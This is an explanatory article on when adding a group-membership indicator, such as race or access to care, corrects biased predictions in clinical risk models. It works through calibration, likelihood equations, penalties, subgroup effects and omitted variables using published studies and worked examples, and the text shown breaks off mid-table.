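# Adding Group Membership to Clinical Risk Models: When It Corrects Biased Predictions and When It Cannot

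## How a risk model can be wrong for one group of patients

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will develop one within a stated period. Doctors use such models to help decide who should get a drug, a scan, a biopsy or a referral. A model can be accurate for patients as a whole but underestimate or overestimate risk for one group, such as Black women or people who put off care because of its cost. If it underestimates their risk, members of that group miss treatment that other patients at the same real risk receive. A common fix is to add a yes/no variable for group membership, which lets the model give members a different estimate. Whether this works depends on why the estimates were wrong. When the variable is race, people also disagree about whether to use it even where it works.

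### From features to a decision

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines a clinical prediction model as one that calculates a prediction for an individual from that individual's characteristics. These characteristics are the model's features. A traditional regression model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Machine learning methods such as neural networks combine the features in more complicated ways, but they also produce a probability.

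A familiar example in the United States is PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association developed in 2023. A doctor enters the patient's age, sex, total and HDL cholesterol, systolic blood pressure and kidney function, along with whether the patient has diabetes, smokes, or takes statins or blood pressure drugs. The equations estimate the patient's probability of cardiovascular disease (heart attack, stroke or heart failure) over the next ten years. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated the equations' estimates for hypothetical people with average values. For a woman with average values, the estimated ten-year risk is 0.3% at age 30 and 17.4% at age 79. For a 50-year-old woman, increasing only systolic blood pressure from 90 to 200 raises the estimate from 1.4% to 8.2%.

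Doctors use a threshold to turn the predicted probability into a treatment decision. The 2025 US guideline on high blood pressure sets the threshold for starting medication at 7.5%, which the average woman reaches at 68 and the average man at 63 in calculations by Krishnan and colleagues. The threshold for statins is lower, and it applies to a version of PREVENT that leaves out heart failure. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the 2026 guideline recommends drug treatment at a ten-year risk of 5% or more and considers it reasonable from 3% to just under 5%, after a discussion between doctor and patient. At thresholds this low, small errors matter. If a patient's real risk is 6% and the formula gives 4%, treatment that should be recommended becomes only an option to discuss.

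### Checking the predictions

We can observe whether a patient has a heart attack but not how probable it was, so we have to check a model's predictions across many patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the share of people who have the outcome. If a model gives 100 people a 10% risk each, about 10 of them should have a heart attack.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies various performance measures to one model, ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant in women awaiting surgery. The data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The simplest check is to add up the predicted probabilities, which gives the expected number of events, and divide by the number that occurred. The result is the E/O ratio (expected over observed). A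 ratio below 1 means that the model underpredicts, and a ratio above 1 means that it overpredicts. The paper reports the inverse, 1.23 observed cancers for every expected one, which makes an E/O ratio of about 0.81. The predicted probabilities added up to roughly 353 cancers when there were 434.

The E/O ratio can be close to 1 even when high predictions are too high and low ones too low, because the two errors cancel. The calibration slope detects this. An analyst fits a new regression of the actual outcomes on the model's own predictions (on the log-odds scale, where the odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event), and the slope is the weight on those predictions. A slope of 1 means the predictions have the right spread, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Riley and colleagues applied a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack to 38,642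 patients and found a slope of 0.72. Where the model predicted risks above 0.3, the actual risks were about 0.05 to 0.3 lower. Yet the number of observed deaths was 1.01 times the expected number. Their second example, a model of breast cancer recurrence, had an acceptable slope of 1.10, but there were 27% more recurrences than expected. Neither number can replace the other, and Riley and colleagues recommend reporting both with a plot of predicted against observed risk.

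Discrimination is how well a model ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, so it ranked the woman with cancer above the woman without it in 91 of every 100 such pairs. The size of the probabilities does not affect the AUC, as long as their order stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for more extensive surgery. A model can therefore rank the members of a group well while giving all of them risks that are too low, and the group's AUC will not show the error.

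Sensitivity and specificity depend on the risk threshold for flagging a patient. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer, a sensitivity of 95%, and did not flag 296 of the 460 women without cancer, a specificity of 64%. Raising the threshold would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Underpredicting risk for one group has the same effect on that group as raising the threshold, so the model misses more of its sick members.

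Finally, net benefit puts correct and unnecessary treatment on one scale, and the threshold t supplies the exchange rate:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of people with the outcome whom the model flags (true positives), FP is the number without the outcome whom it flags (false positives), and n is the total number of people. A threshold of 10% implies that doctors would accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each needed one, so each unnecessary operation counts for a ninth of a needed one. ADNEX therefore scores (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. Operating extensively on everyone would score 0.43, and operating extensively on no one would score 0. Before rounding, ADNEX's advantage over operating extensively on everyone is equivalent to correctly treating about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women, with no extra unnecessary surgery.

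### Right overall and wrong in both halves

All of these measures can be calculated for a whole population or for one group within it, and the results can differ a lot. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) defines a model as well calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of s, a share s has the outcome, for every value of s. It defines a model as miscalibrated within subgroups if that equality fails for some group at some value of s. A model can be well calibrated overall and still miscalibrated within subgroups, because an error in one group can cancel an opposite error in another.

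In *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, Hoessly (2026) constructs an example with 50 men and 50 women. The model gives each person a risk of either 0.8 or 0.2, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 0.5 or above.

| Group | Predicted risk | People | Real risk | Events expected by the model | Events that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 4 |
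| Men | 0.2 | 40 | 0.1 | 8 | 4 |
| Women | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | 32 | 36 |
| Women | 0.2 | 10 | 0.6 | 2 | 6 |

Across all 100 people, the predicted risks match the observed event rates. Of the 50 people with a predicted risk of 0.8, 40 have the event, and of the 50 with a predicted risk of 0.2, 10 do, so the overall ratio of expected to observed events (E/O) is 1. But the model predicts 16 events among men and 8 occur, a ratio of 2, while it predicts 34 among women and 42 occur, a ratio of 0.81.

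The treatment decisions go wrong too. Only 4 of the 10 men whom doctors treat have the event, fewer than the half needed to justify treatment, so the men would do better if doctors ignored the model and treated none of them. Among the 10 women who go untreated, 6 have the event, so the women would do better if doctors treated all of them. Yet the model looks very useful in the population as a whole, with a net benefit of 0.30, compared with 0 for treating everyone or no one. Treating all the women and none of the men, a rule that uses no medical information, has a higher net benefit of 0.34.

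Hoessly chose these numbers to make the pattern obvious, but it also occurs in real data. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) used the records of 77,836 adults to build a colorectal cancer model that did not include race. The model underpredicted risk for Black participants and overpredicted it for White participants.

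Calibration for every possible kind of patient would require predictions to match outcomes for every combination of feature values, which Van Calster and colleagues call practically unachievable. Analysts instead choose some groups in advance, for instance by sex or ethnicity, and check calibration within them.

Treatment can also distort checks of a model's accuracy. If doctors give statins to patients with high predicted risk and the statins prevent some heart attacks, the model will seem to overpredict, even if its estimates were right for people without treatment. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* compares predictions with the outcomes patients would have had untreated. If one group gets more treatment than another, comparing their expected-to-observed (E/O) ratios without accounting for treatment can suggest a bias that doesn't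 exist or hide a real one.

### The group indicator, and where the error comes from

The yes/no variable is a group indicator, which equals 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. In Hoessly's example, it might be 1 for women and 0 for men.

A group indicator can correct a model's predictions only if there is differential risk, meaning that outcome rates differ between groups even among people with the same values of the model's other features. If 12% of one group and 8% of another develop diabetes, but the whole gap comes from age and the model already includes age, an indicator would add nothing, because people of the same age have the same risk in both groups. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, apply this condition to people with low access to care, who have delayed care or had trouble affording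 it. They reason that an indicator for access could improve a diabetes model if these patients had a different risk of diabetes that the model's other features did not capture.

The men and women in Hoessly's paper show differential risk if doctors know only their sex and the model's score. The women's odds of the event are 13.5 times the men's at a score of 0.8 and also at 0.2, so adding a single indicator term for sex can close the gap completely.

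Differential risk describes rates in a dataset, and it can arise in at least four ways. The model may lack a cause of the disease that is more common in one group, such as exposure to pollution. A feature may be less reliable for one group. For example, a blank family history of cancer is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient, because the doctor may never have asked or the patient may not have known. The recorded outcome may be a poor measure of the real one. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* describes a health care algorithm that used patients' use of care to measure how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Finally, the developers may have had too little data, so that the model's weights partly reflect chance and its predictions are inaccurate for new patients.

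Any of these could produce an E/O ratio of 0.8 in a group. A badly recorded outcome is the hardest to spot, because the analyst usually calculates the ratio from the same faulty records. The ratio can then be exactly 1 even when the model underestimates the group's real illness.

Medical formulas included group terms long before anyone analysed them this way. Sex is still routinely included, and PREVENT has separate equations for women and men. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, trace the use of race back to the spirometer, a mid-19th-century instrument for measuring lung capacity. Samuel Cartwright, a plantation physician, used it to argue that Black people were fit for enslavement. By the late 20th century, race terms were common in formulas for the lungs, the kidneys and childbirth, and one kidney formula raised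 Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%. The practice was widely challenged in 2020. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in plain sight*, warned that race-adjusted algorithms could lead to diagnostic errors and delays in care, and the US Congress asked a federal health agency to review them. Several formulas have since dropped race, including the main US heart-risk calculator, where PREVENT replaced equations that differed by race as well as sex.

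## What the indicator does to the predictions

The effect of dropping a race term from a medical formula depends on what the term did. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in logistic regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't.

### One constant for every member

Without a group indicator, a logistic regression model has this form:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

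Here p is the predicted probability, the x's are the patient's features, the b's are their weights, and b₀ is a starting value called the intercept. The left-hand side is the log-odds. Adding the group indicator G gives:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ + cG

For people outside the group, the last term is zero. For members, the model adds c to the log-odds, whatever their age, blood pressure or other features, which multiplies their odds by eᶜ. If c is 0.7, the odds roughly double. The change in probability depends on the patient's risk before c is added. Doubling the odds raises a 2% risk to 3.9% and a 30% risk to 46%.

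The indicator adds the same constant to the log-odds of every member of the group, so the constant cannot change the order in which the model ranks them or the group's calibration slope. But fitting the model sets all the weights together, so adding an indicator usually changes the b's a little too, and only those changes can alter the ranking within the group.

### Why expected events equal observed events

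Software fits a logistic regression by choosing the weights that make the actual outcomes as probable as possible. Let y be 1 for a patient who had the event and 0 for one who did not. The quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood:

Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

At the maximum, a small change in any weight makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each weight is zero. The derivative of log p with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. Each patient therefore contributes y − p, multiplied by the value of the feature whose weight is changing. For every feature x, the fitted model satisfies:

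Σ x(y − p) = 0

The intercept acts as a feature that equals 1 for everyone, so its equation is Σ(y − p) = 0, and the predicted probabilities across all patients add up to the number of events. In the indicator's equation, the terms for patients outside the group are zero because their G is 0, so the members' predicted probabilities must add up to their own number of events. The E/O ratio in the group is therefore exactly 1. Subtracting the group's totals from the overall totals shows that it is exactly 1 for non-members too.

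This derivation holds even if the rest of the model is wrong. *Covariate adjustment and prediction of mean response in randomised trials* (2017) uses the same equation for an indicator of which treatment a trial participant received, and shows that the average predictions remain trustworthy in large trials even if every other relationship in the model is wrong. An E/O ratio of 1 in the development data is therefore no evidence that a clinical risk model describes the group well.

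The equality holds for maximum likelihood with the canonical link, which for yes/no outcomes is the log-odds. *The Balance Property* (2026) shows that it generally fails with other links. It also holds only on the data used for fitting. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) illustrates both points with insurance claims for workplace injuries. A Poisson model, which has the property, had an average error of 0 on the claims used for fitting and 125 on new claims, a difference that chance could easily produce. A gamma model with a different link had average errors of −1,335 on the fitting data and −1,207 on the new claims. Because the Poisson model included gender, its average error was also 0 for women and for men in the fitting data, and it stayed close to 0 for both on the new claims.

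### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, including 200 with a certain symptom. The symptom quadruples risk in both groups. People in B have twice the risk of people in A with the same symptom status, a difference called differential risk.

| Group | Symptom | People | Events | Real risk | Predicted without indicator | Predicted with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
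| A | No | 800 | 40 | 5% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| A | Yes | 200 | 40 | 20% | 30% | 21.3% |
| B | No | 800 | 80 | 10% | 7.5% | 10.3% |
| B | Yes | 200 | 80 | 40% | 30% | 38.7% |

A model that contains only the symptom gives everyone with the same symptom status the average of the two groups' risks. The expected number of events is 120 in each group, but 80 occur in A and 160 in B, so the E/O ratio is 1.5 in A and 0.75 in B. An indicator for B adds a fitted constant of 0.85 to the log odds of everyone in B, which multiplies their odds by 2.34. The expected numbers become 80 in A and 160 in B, and both ratios become 1.

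Adding the indicator doesn't change the AUC within either group. In A, half of the people who have the event have the symptom, compared with 160 of the 920 who don't have the event, so the AUC is 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.68 for B. The overall AUC rises from 0.67 to 0.72 only because the model now ranks a person in B above a person in A with the same symptom status.

Adding the indicator slightly increased the symptom's weight, so that having the symptom multiplies the odds by 5.50 instead of 5.29. The change is small partly because the symptom is equally common in A and B. Had it been more common in B, its weight in the model without the indicator would have included some of B's extra risk. In a model with many features, a change in weight can reorder patients, though usually not by much, but this can't happen with a single yes/no feature.

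### How much accuracy there is to gain

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give a formula for the most that knowledge of group membership can add. They measure error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If X stands for the other features and Y for the outcome, the best possible model that knows both X and G has a lower error than the best possible model that knows only X, by this amount:

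E[Var(E[Y | X, G] | X)]

The inner term, E[Y | X, G], is the real risk of people with given features in a given group. The variance measures how much this risk differs between the groups among people with the same features, and the outer E averages that variance over all patients. In the worked example, people without the symptom have risks of 5% and 10%, each 2.5 percentage points from their average, so the variance is 0.025², or 0.000625. For people with the symptom, it is 0.1², or 0.01. Four fifths of people have no symptom, so the average variance is 0.0025. Knowing the group can reduce the squared error by that amount, from 0.0975 to 0.0950. A logistic model with one indicator achieves about 98% of that reduction, even though its predictions are up to 1.3 percentage points from the real risks.

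The gain is zero if there is no differential risk. It is also zero if group membership can be determined from the other features, because a flexible enough model can then predict members' risk separately without an indicator.

Liu and colleagues also show that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups, without any special fairness constraint. They prove that a group's average calibration error, when the model minimises squared error, is at most

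2√(excess error/group's share of the population)

where the excess error is how much worse the model does than the best possible model that knows the group. They tested this on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without gender and race as features, the predictions were only slightly less well calibrated by group, and the groups' confidence intervals overlapped at every tenth of the score. An analyst who adds an indicator to a model like that will see almost no change.

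But Liu and colleagues state in their conclusion that the result depends on the other features predicting membership fairly well. Census records include details such as occupation and education. Many medical formulas use only a handful of measurements, which are weak predictors of whether a patient is Black or delays care because of cost, so there is less reason to expect these formulas to be calibrated for such groups. The limit is also weaker for small groups. For the same excess error, it is about seven times as high for a group that makes up 1% of the population as for one that makes up half.

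### Advanced breast cancer with and without race

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US network of mammography registries, has a model that estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer (here, stage II or higher) over six years of screening. Doctors can use it to decide how often she needs a mammogram and whether she needs additional imaging. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares this model with a version refitted without race and ethnicity. The data covered 931,186 women aged 40 to 74, about 3.3 million screening mammograms and 1,870 advanced cancers. Both versions included age, family history, earlier biopsies, body mass index and breast density. The E/O ratios below are for women who had a mammogram every year.

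| Group | Advanced cancers | E/O without race | E/O with race | AUC without race | AUC with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 72 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.664 | 0.658 |
| Black | 192 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.656 | 0.653 |
| Hispanic | 48 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.663 | 0.666 |
| White | 736 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.682 | 0.684 |
| Other or multiple race | 22 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.695 | 0.679 |

The race-unaware model predicted about 117 cancers among Black women, but 192 occurred. Adding race brought the ratio of predicted to observed cancers to 1.00 and barely changed the AUC for Black women, the same pattern as in the worked example.

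However, Kerlikowske and colleagues calculated these perfect ratios on the same mammograms they had used to build the model. The model is a set of unpenalised logistic regressions with race as a feature, so the likelihood equations make the E/O ratio 1.00 in all five racial groups, for both annual screening and screening every two years. *Cumulative Advanced Breast Cancer Risk Prediction Model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which first presented the model, also reported E/O ratios calculated on the data used to fit it. It used cross-validation, which tests a model on data left out of the fitting, to check the AUC but not the E/O ratios. The AUC fell by only 0.013, so there was little overfitting overall.

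The ratio of 0.61 is informative because the fitting does not force it to any particular value. Black women in these registries had about 64% more advanced cancers than their other recorded risk factors would predict, and the ratio's confidence interval, 0.53 to 0.70, is far from 1. For the race-aware model, the interval of 0.88 to 1.15 is more informative than the ratio of 1.00. With 192 cancers, the true ratio for similar women is uncertain by roughly 15% either way, but even the ends of that range are much closer to 1 than 0.61 is. The study did not test how well the correction would hold for women outside the registries or in later years.

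The change in level greatly affected who counted as high risk. Kerlikowske and colleagues called a woman's risk intermediate or high if it was in the top quarter of all women's. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer under annual screening, the race-unaware model put 47.5% in that category and the race-aware model put 75.3% there. Among Asian women who developed it, the share fell from 16.7% to 6.1%. The AUC barely changed, so the race-aware model was no better at telling which Black women would get cancer. It gave all of them higher estimates, which raised the share of all Black women in the category from 24.1% to 58.5%, and almost all of these women would never develop advanced cancer. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the harms of extra screening, which the study did not measure.

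### A tool that race did not change

Removing race from a model sometimes makes little difference to its measured performance. The International IgA Nephropathy Prediction Tool estimates the risk that a patient with IgA nephropathy, an immune disease of the kidney, will lose half of their kidney function or develop kidney failure. Its developers published versions with and without race. In *External validation of the international IgA nephropathy prediction tool*, Phongphithakchai, Thongrueang and colleagues (2026) applied both versions to 133 patients in Thailand, 45 of whom had one of these outcomes. The C-statistic, a version of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.753 with race and 0.754 without. The calibration slope was 1.05 with race and 1.01 without.

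This is weak evidence that race is unnecessary in the tool. If nearly all the patients have the same value for race, the race term adds the same constant to nearly everyone's score, so it can hardly change the ranking or the slope. It would change the E/O ratio, but the study's main calibration measure was the slope, and with so few patients its confidence interval ran from about 0.5 to 1.7. Phongphithakchai and colleagues limit their conclusion to this relatively homogeneous population.

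### When one constant is not enough

An indicator assumes that every other feature counts the same in both groups. If it doesn't, the model needs an interaction term, which is the product of the indicator and another feature:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x + cG + d(x × G)

The feature x now has a weight of b₁ outside the group and b₁ + d inside it. The interaction term adds a likelihood equation. If x is a symptom, the predicted number of events in the training data must match the observed number among members who have the symptom, as well as among all members.

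In the worked example, the symptom quadruples risk in both groups, but the model still needs an interaction term. Logistic regression works with odds, and the symptom multiplies the odds by 4.75 in A and by 6 in B. Without the interaction term, the model with a single indicator predicted 38.7% for people in B with the symptom, when their real risk was 40%. Adding the term makes all four predictions exact. However, a standard test of the interaction on these 2,000 people gives a p-value of about 0.44, so an analyst who did not know the real risks would have no reason to include it.

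The difference can be larger in medical data. For example, a blank family history is weaker evidence for Black patients, and a constant can't represent that.

An unpenalised logistic regression that includes an indicator and its interaction with every other feature gives the same predictions as two separate models, one for each group. PREVENT uses separate models for women and men. The breast cancer model consists of four separate regressions, one for each combination of menopausal status (before or after) and screening interval (annual or two-yearly), and each includes indicators for race. In the 2022 study, family history and dense breasts had stronger associations with advanced cancer before menopause, while obesity and being Black had stronger associations after it. The constant for Black women therefore depends on menopausal status, but it is the same for every Black woman within a regression.

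Separate models can capture any difference between groups, but each one is trained on fewer people. A model for Black patients alone can't use the White patients' data to estimate the effect of age, as a pooled model can. If age has the same effect in both groups, splitting the data only makes the estimate of that effect noisier.

### Testing for a difference in level or slope

To choose between these options, analysts test how a pooled model goes wrong. They start with the calibration slope regression, whose only feature is the patient's predicted log-odds, L. Adding the indicator G tests for a difference in level. A nonzero weight on G means that members and non-members with the same predicted risk have different real risks. Adding G × L tests whether the slope differs between the groups. If only the level differs, adding one constant to the log-odds of group members is enough.

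*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (Ryder, Badarny and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on patients with acute stroke at one hospital in northern Israel, where 32 of 289 Jewish patients and 10 of 210 Arab patients died in hospital. The researchers fitted a pooled model to the 487 patients with usable blood tests, using age, sex, stroke severity and C-reactive protein (CRP, a blood marker of inflammation), but no indicator for group. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among the Jewish patients and 31 occurred, an E/O ratio of 0.82. Among the Arab patients it predicted 15.6 and 10 occurred, a ratio of 1.56.

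At the same predicted risk, Jewish patients had about twice the odds of dying as Arab patients. The difference in level was 0.73 on the log-odds scale (confidence interval 0.01 to 1.53, p = 0.048). The slopes, 0.92 for Jewish patients and 1.08 for Arab patients, did not differ significantly (p = 0.751). Based on these results, a single indicator looks like the right correction.

But the same data also show that the slope test can miss a difference in how a feature affects each group's risk. Ryder and colleagues tested interactions between group and three of the features and found that the effect of CRP differed between groups. A tenfold increase in CRP multiplied the odds of death by 4.78 among Arab patients but had no clear effect among Jewish patients (odds ratio 0.85). The pooled model averaged these effects into a weight near zero, so CRP hardly influenced its predictions. The slope test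 uses only those predictions, so CRP could not affect its result much.

The interaction depends on a few patients with high CRP. Among patients with CRP above 50, 4 of the 17 Arab patients died and none of the 15 Jewish patients did. When the researchers limited the analysis to patients with CRP of 50 or less, the interaction was no longer detectable. Four deaths are too few to justify a separate weight for CRP. The evidence for an indicator isn't strong either. When the team estimated the group difference directly, adjusting for age, sex and stroke severity, the p-value was 0.062, and it ranged from 0.037 to 0.062 depending on the other features in the model and how the team handled CRP. The team calls its findings exploratory and asks for a larger study.

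Ryder and colleagues also avoid the common mistake of concluding that a predictor's effect differs between groups because it is significant in only one of them. Age was a significant predictor of death among Jewish patients but not among Arab patients. With 10 deaths, though, a real effect of age could easily fail to reach significance. The researchers tested the interaction directly and found no significant difference in the effect of age between the groups (p = 0.204).

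### Small groups and penalties

The number of events in the group limits the precision of its estimated constant. As a rule of thumb, with n events, the 95% confidence interval for the group's event rate runs from the estimate divided by e^(1.96/√n) to the estimate multiplied by the same factor. With the 192 cancers among Black women, that factor is 1.15. With the 10 deaths among Arab patients, it is 1.86, so the data are consistent with rates from just over half the estimate to nearly twice the estimate. An indicator will still make the E/O ratio exactly 1 on the fitting data for both groups. With only 10 events, much of that correction may be due to chance, and that part will be wrong for new patients.

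Analysts often protect models from chance patterns with a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. This breaks the equality between expected and observed events. One popular method, the lasso, subtracts λ times the absolute size of each weight from the log-likelihood, where λ is a number that the analyst chooses. At the new maximum the indicator's equation becomes:

observed events − expected events = λ

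This applies if the constant is positive. If it is negative, the gap is −λ. In either case the penalty leaves part of the original error uncorrected. With λ = 10 in the worked example, the model would predict 150 events in group B and 90 in group A, instead of 160 and 80. At λ = 40 or more, the penalty would remove the indicator, and the E/O ratios would return to 0.75 and 1.5.

The gap is a fixed number of events, so it does the most damage in small groups. Suppose group B has 100 people instead of 1,000, with the same risks. Now 16 events occur, and the expected number from a model without the indicator is 8.7, an E/O ratio of 0.55. The shortfall of 7.3 is smaller than 10, so a penalty of 10 removes the indicator, although the predictions are even further from the group's risk than they were with 1,000 people. In the census experiments of Liu and colleagues, stronger lasso penalties widened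 the calibration differences between groups. Analysts can exempt the indicator from the penalty, which makes expected and observed events equal again, but then the constant for a small group again depends heavily on chance.

Firth's method, another penalty, helps when events are so rare that ordinary weights become extreme. Only 1 of 96 Arab women in the Israeli study died, and the method raised the odds ratio for being a woman from 0.07 to 0.11. But it also pulls predicted probabilities towards 50%, which makes them too high for a rare outcome. Ryder and colleagues therefore used it to estimate associations but not to predict risk.

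### Groups within groups

The likelihood equations guarantee that the predicted number of events matches the observed number only for groups that have an indicator. A model with one indicator for sex and one for age group will predict the right number of events among women and among people over 60, but not necessarily among women over 60.

*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 101 people. All 25 young men and all 25 old women have the condition, and none of the 24 young women or 27 old men do. A classifier with one indicator for sex and one for age can raise a person's score for being young and for being a woman. It has to do both to classify the young men and old women correctly, so it also classifies every young woman as having the condition. It makes 24 mistakes, compared with 50 for a model that ignores sex and age, but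 all 24 are on young women, for whom the simpler model makes none. A logistic regression with the same two indicators would predict about 12.6 cases among the young women, though none of them has it. Its E/O ratio would be exactly 1 for women, men, the young and the old.

The problem also appears in real data, in milder forms. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained a logistic regression to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients, with and without indicators for sex and age group. Adding the indicators reduced the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error rate fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

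In four of six clinical datasets, adding a separate indicator for each attribute to a logistic regression significantly increased the rate of yes/no errors for at least one combined group. Some of these increases may be due to chance, because the researchers tested four to six groups per dataset and accepted a 10% risk of a false positive in each test, and one dataset had only 181 patients. But the mechanism is clear from the equations, and there is no reason to think it occurs only in constructed examples.

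The researchers tried adding an indicator for every combination of groups, such as women over 60, and fitting a separate model for each combination, but neither always worked. For one set of cardiac patients, separate models removed all the harm. For another, indicators for each combination corrected the predictions for older men but made them worse for older women. In a dataset of intensive care patients, separate models raised the error by about 10 percentage points for people over 30 with HIV.

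Suriyakumar and colleagues predicted death among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, using indicators for sex and race. Adding the indicators reduced overall error by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose recorded race was neither Black nor White. The second group would have received more accurate predictions by reporting a different race. For Black men, the AUC improved slightly but the error rate rose, so whether an indicator appears to help can depend on the measure. The simplest remedy they propose is to give each group whichever model predicts best for it, including the model without any indicators.

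Analysts need to know which groups a model harms, and they can search for them if they have no list in mind. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* does this by building a tree. At each step, the method finds the feature along which predicted and observed events differ most, splits the patients there if the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and repeats the process in each part. In six models of death after a heart attack, it repeatedly found that performance differed by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

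Searching can't make up for a shortage of patients, however. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) calculate the lowest possible error rate of a test for benefit or harm to each group, given the group sizes, the number of personal attributes and the size of the effect. They find that for some real datasets no test would be reliable. Each added yes/no attribute doubles the number of groups. In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) prove that with 19 such attributes, data on all eight billion people alive would not be enough to verify that every group benefits. Those attributes would create 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people each on average, and the test would have to be right about all of them at once.

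## Omitted variables: what the indicator stands in for

Fitting a group indicator makes the group's expected events match its observed events, but it does not explain why they differed. Often they differed because the model omits a cause of the disease that is more common in one group. The algebra of omitted variables shows how much of that cause's effect the indicator can capture and what happens to the rest.

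### Where the missing cause goes

The algebra is exact for linear regression, which predicts the outcome itself and not its log-odds. Suppose the outcome Y depends on a feature X that the model contains and a cause U that nobody measured:

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂U + ε

Here β₁ and β₂ are the true effects of X and U, and ε is everything else, which we assume has nothing to do with X, U or group. The indicator G does not appear, because in this example membership has no effect of its own. But U varies with X and differs between the groups:

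U = π₀ + π₁X + π₂G + v

The number π₁ is how much U rises with X among people in the same group, and π₂ is the gap in U between members and non-members with the same X. The last term, v, is the part of a person's U that neither X nor G can predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

Y = (β₀ + β₂π₀) + (β₁ + β₂π₁)X + β₂π₂G + (β₂v + ε)

With enough data, a model fitted with only X and G gives the indicator a weight of β₂π₂, the effect of the missing cause multiplied by the difference between groups in how common it is. The weight on X is its own effect plus β₂π₁. The person-level part, β₂v, stays unexplained, so two members of the same group with the same X get the same prediction however much their U differs.

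For example, let Y be risk in percentage points, X age in decades, and U exposure to some pollutant (1 if exposed, 0 otherwise). Each decade adds 2 points to risk, and exposure adds 10. Exposure is 5 percentage points more common with each decade of age, and 40 points more common in group B than in group A at the same age. If the model includes age and group but omits exposure, the fitted weight on age is 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5, and the weight on membership of B is 10 × 0.4 = 4.

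Leaving out the indicator changes the weight on age again. If γ₁ is how much the share of people who belong to B rises with X, the weight on X becomes:

β₁ + β₂π₁ + β₂π₂γ₁

If the share of patients in B rises by 10 percentage points with each decade of age, the weight on age is 2.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.9. Older patients in A then get higher estimates partly because older people are more likely to belong to B.

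Insurance regulators worry about the same effect. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) treats it as omitted-variable bias in which the omitted variable is a legally protected trait, such as race. Under 2023 draft rules from Colorado's insurance regulator, a shift in a variable's weight between the two models counts as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination. Age would fail this test in the example, because its weight moves from 2.5 to 2.9.

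Most clinical risk models use logistic regression, where the same pattern holds only roughly. In these models, omitting a strong cause also shrinks the other weights towards zero, even if the cause is equally common at every value of the other features.

### An exposure that nobody recorded

This example leaves out age and keeps the exposure, which raises risk from 4% to 14%. Each group has 1,000 people, and 60% of group B and 20% of group A are exposed.

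| Group | Exposed | People | Events | Real risk | Predicted without indicator | Predicted with indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 200 | 28 | 14% | 8% | 6% |
| A | No | 800 | 32 | 4% | 8% | 6% |
| B | Yes | 600 | 84 | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| B | No | 400 | 16 | 4% | 8% | 10% |

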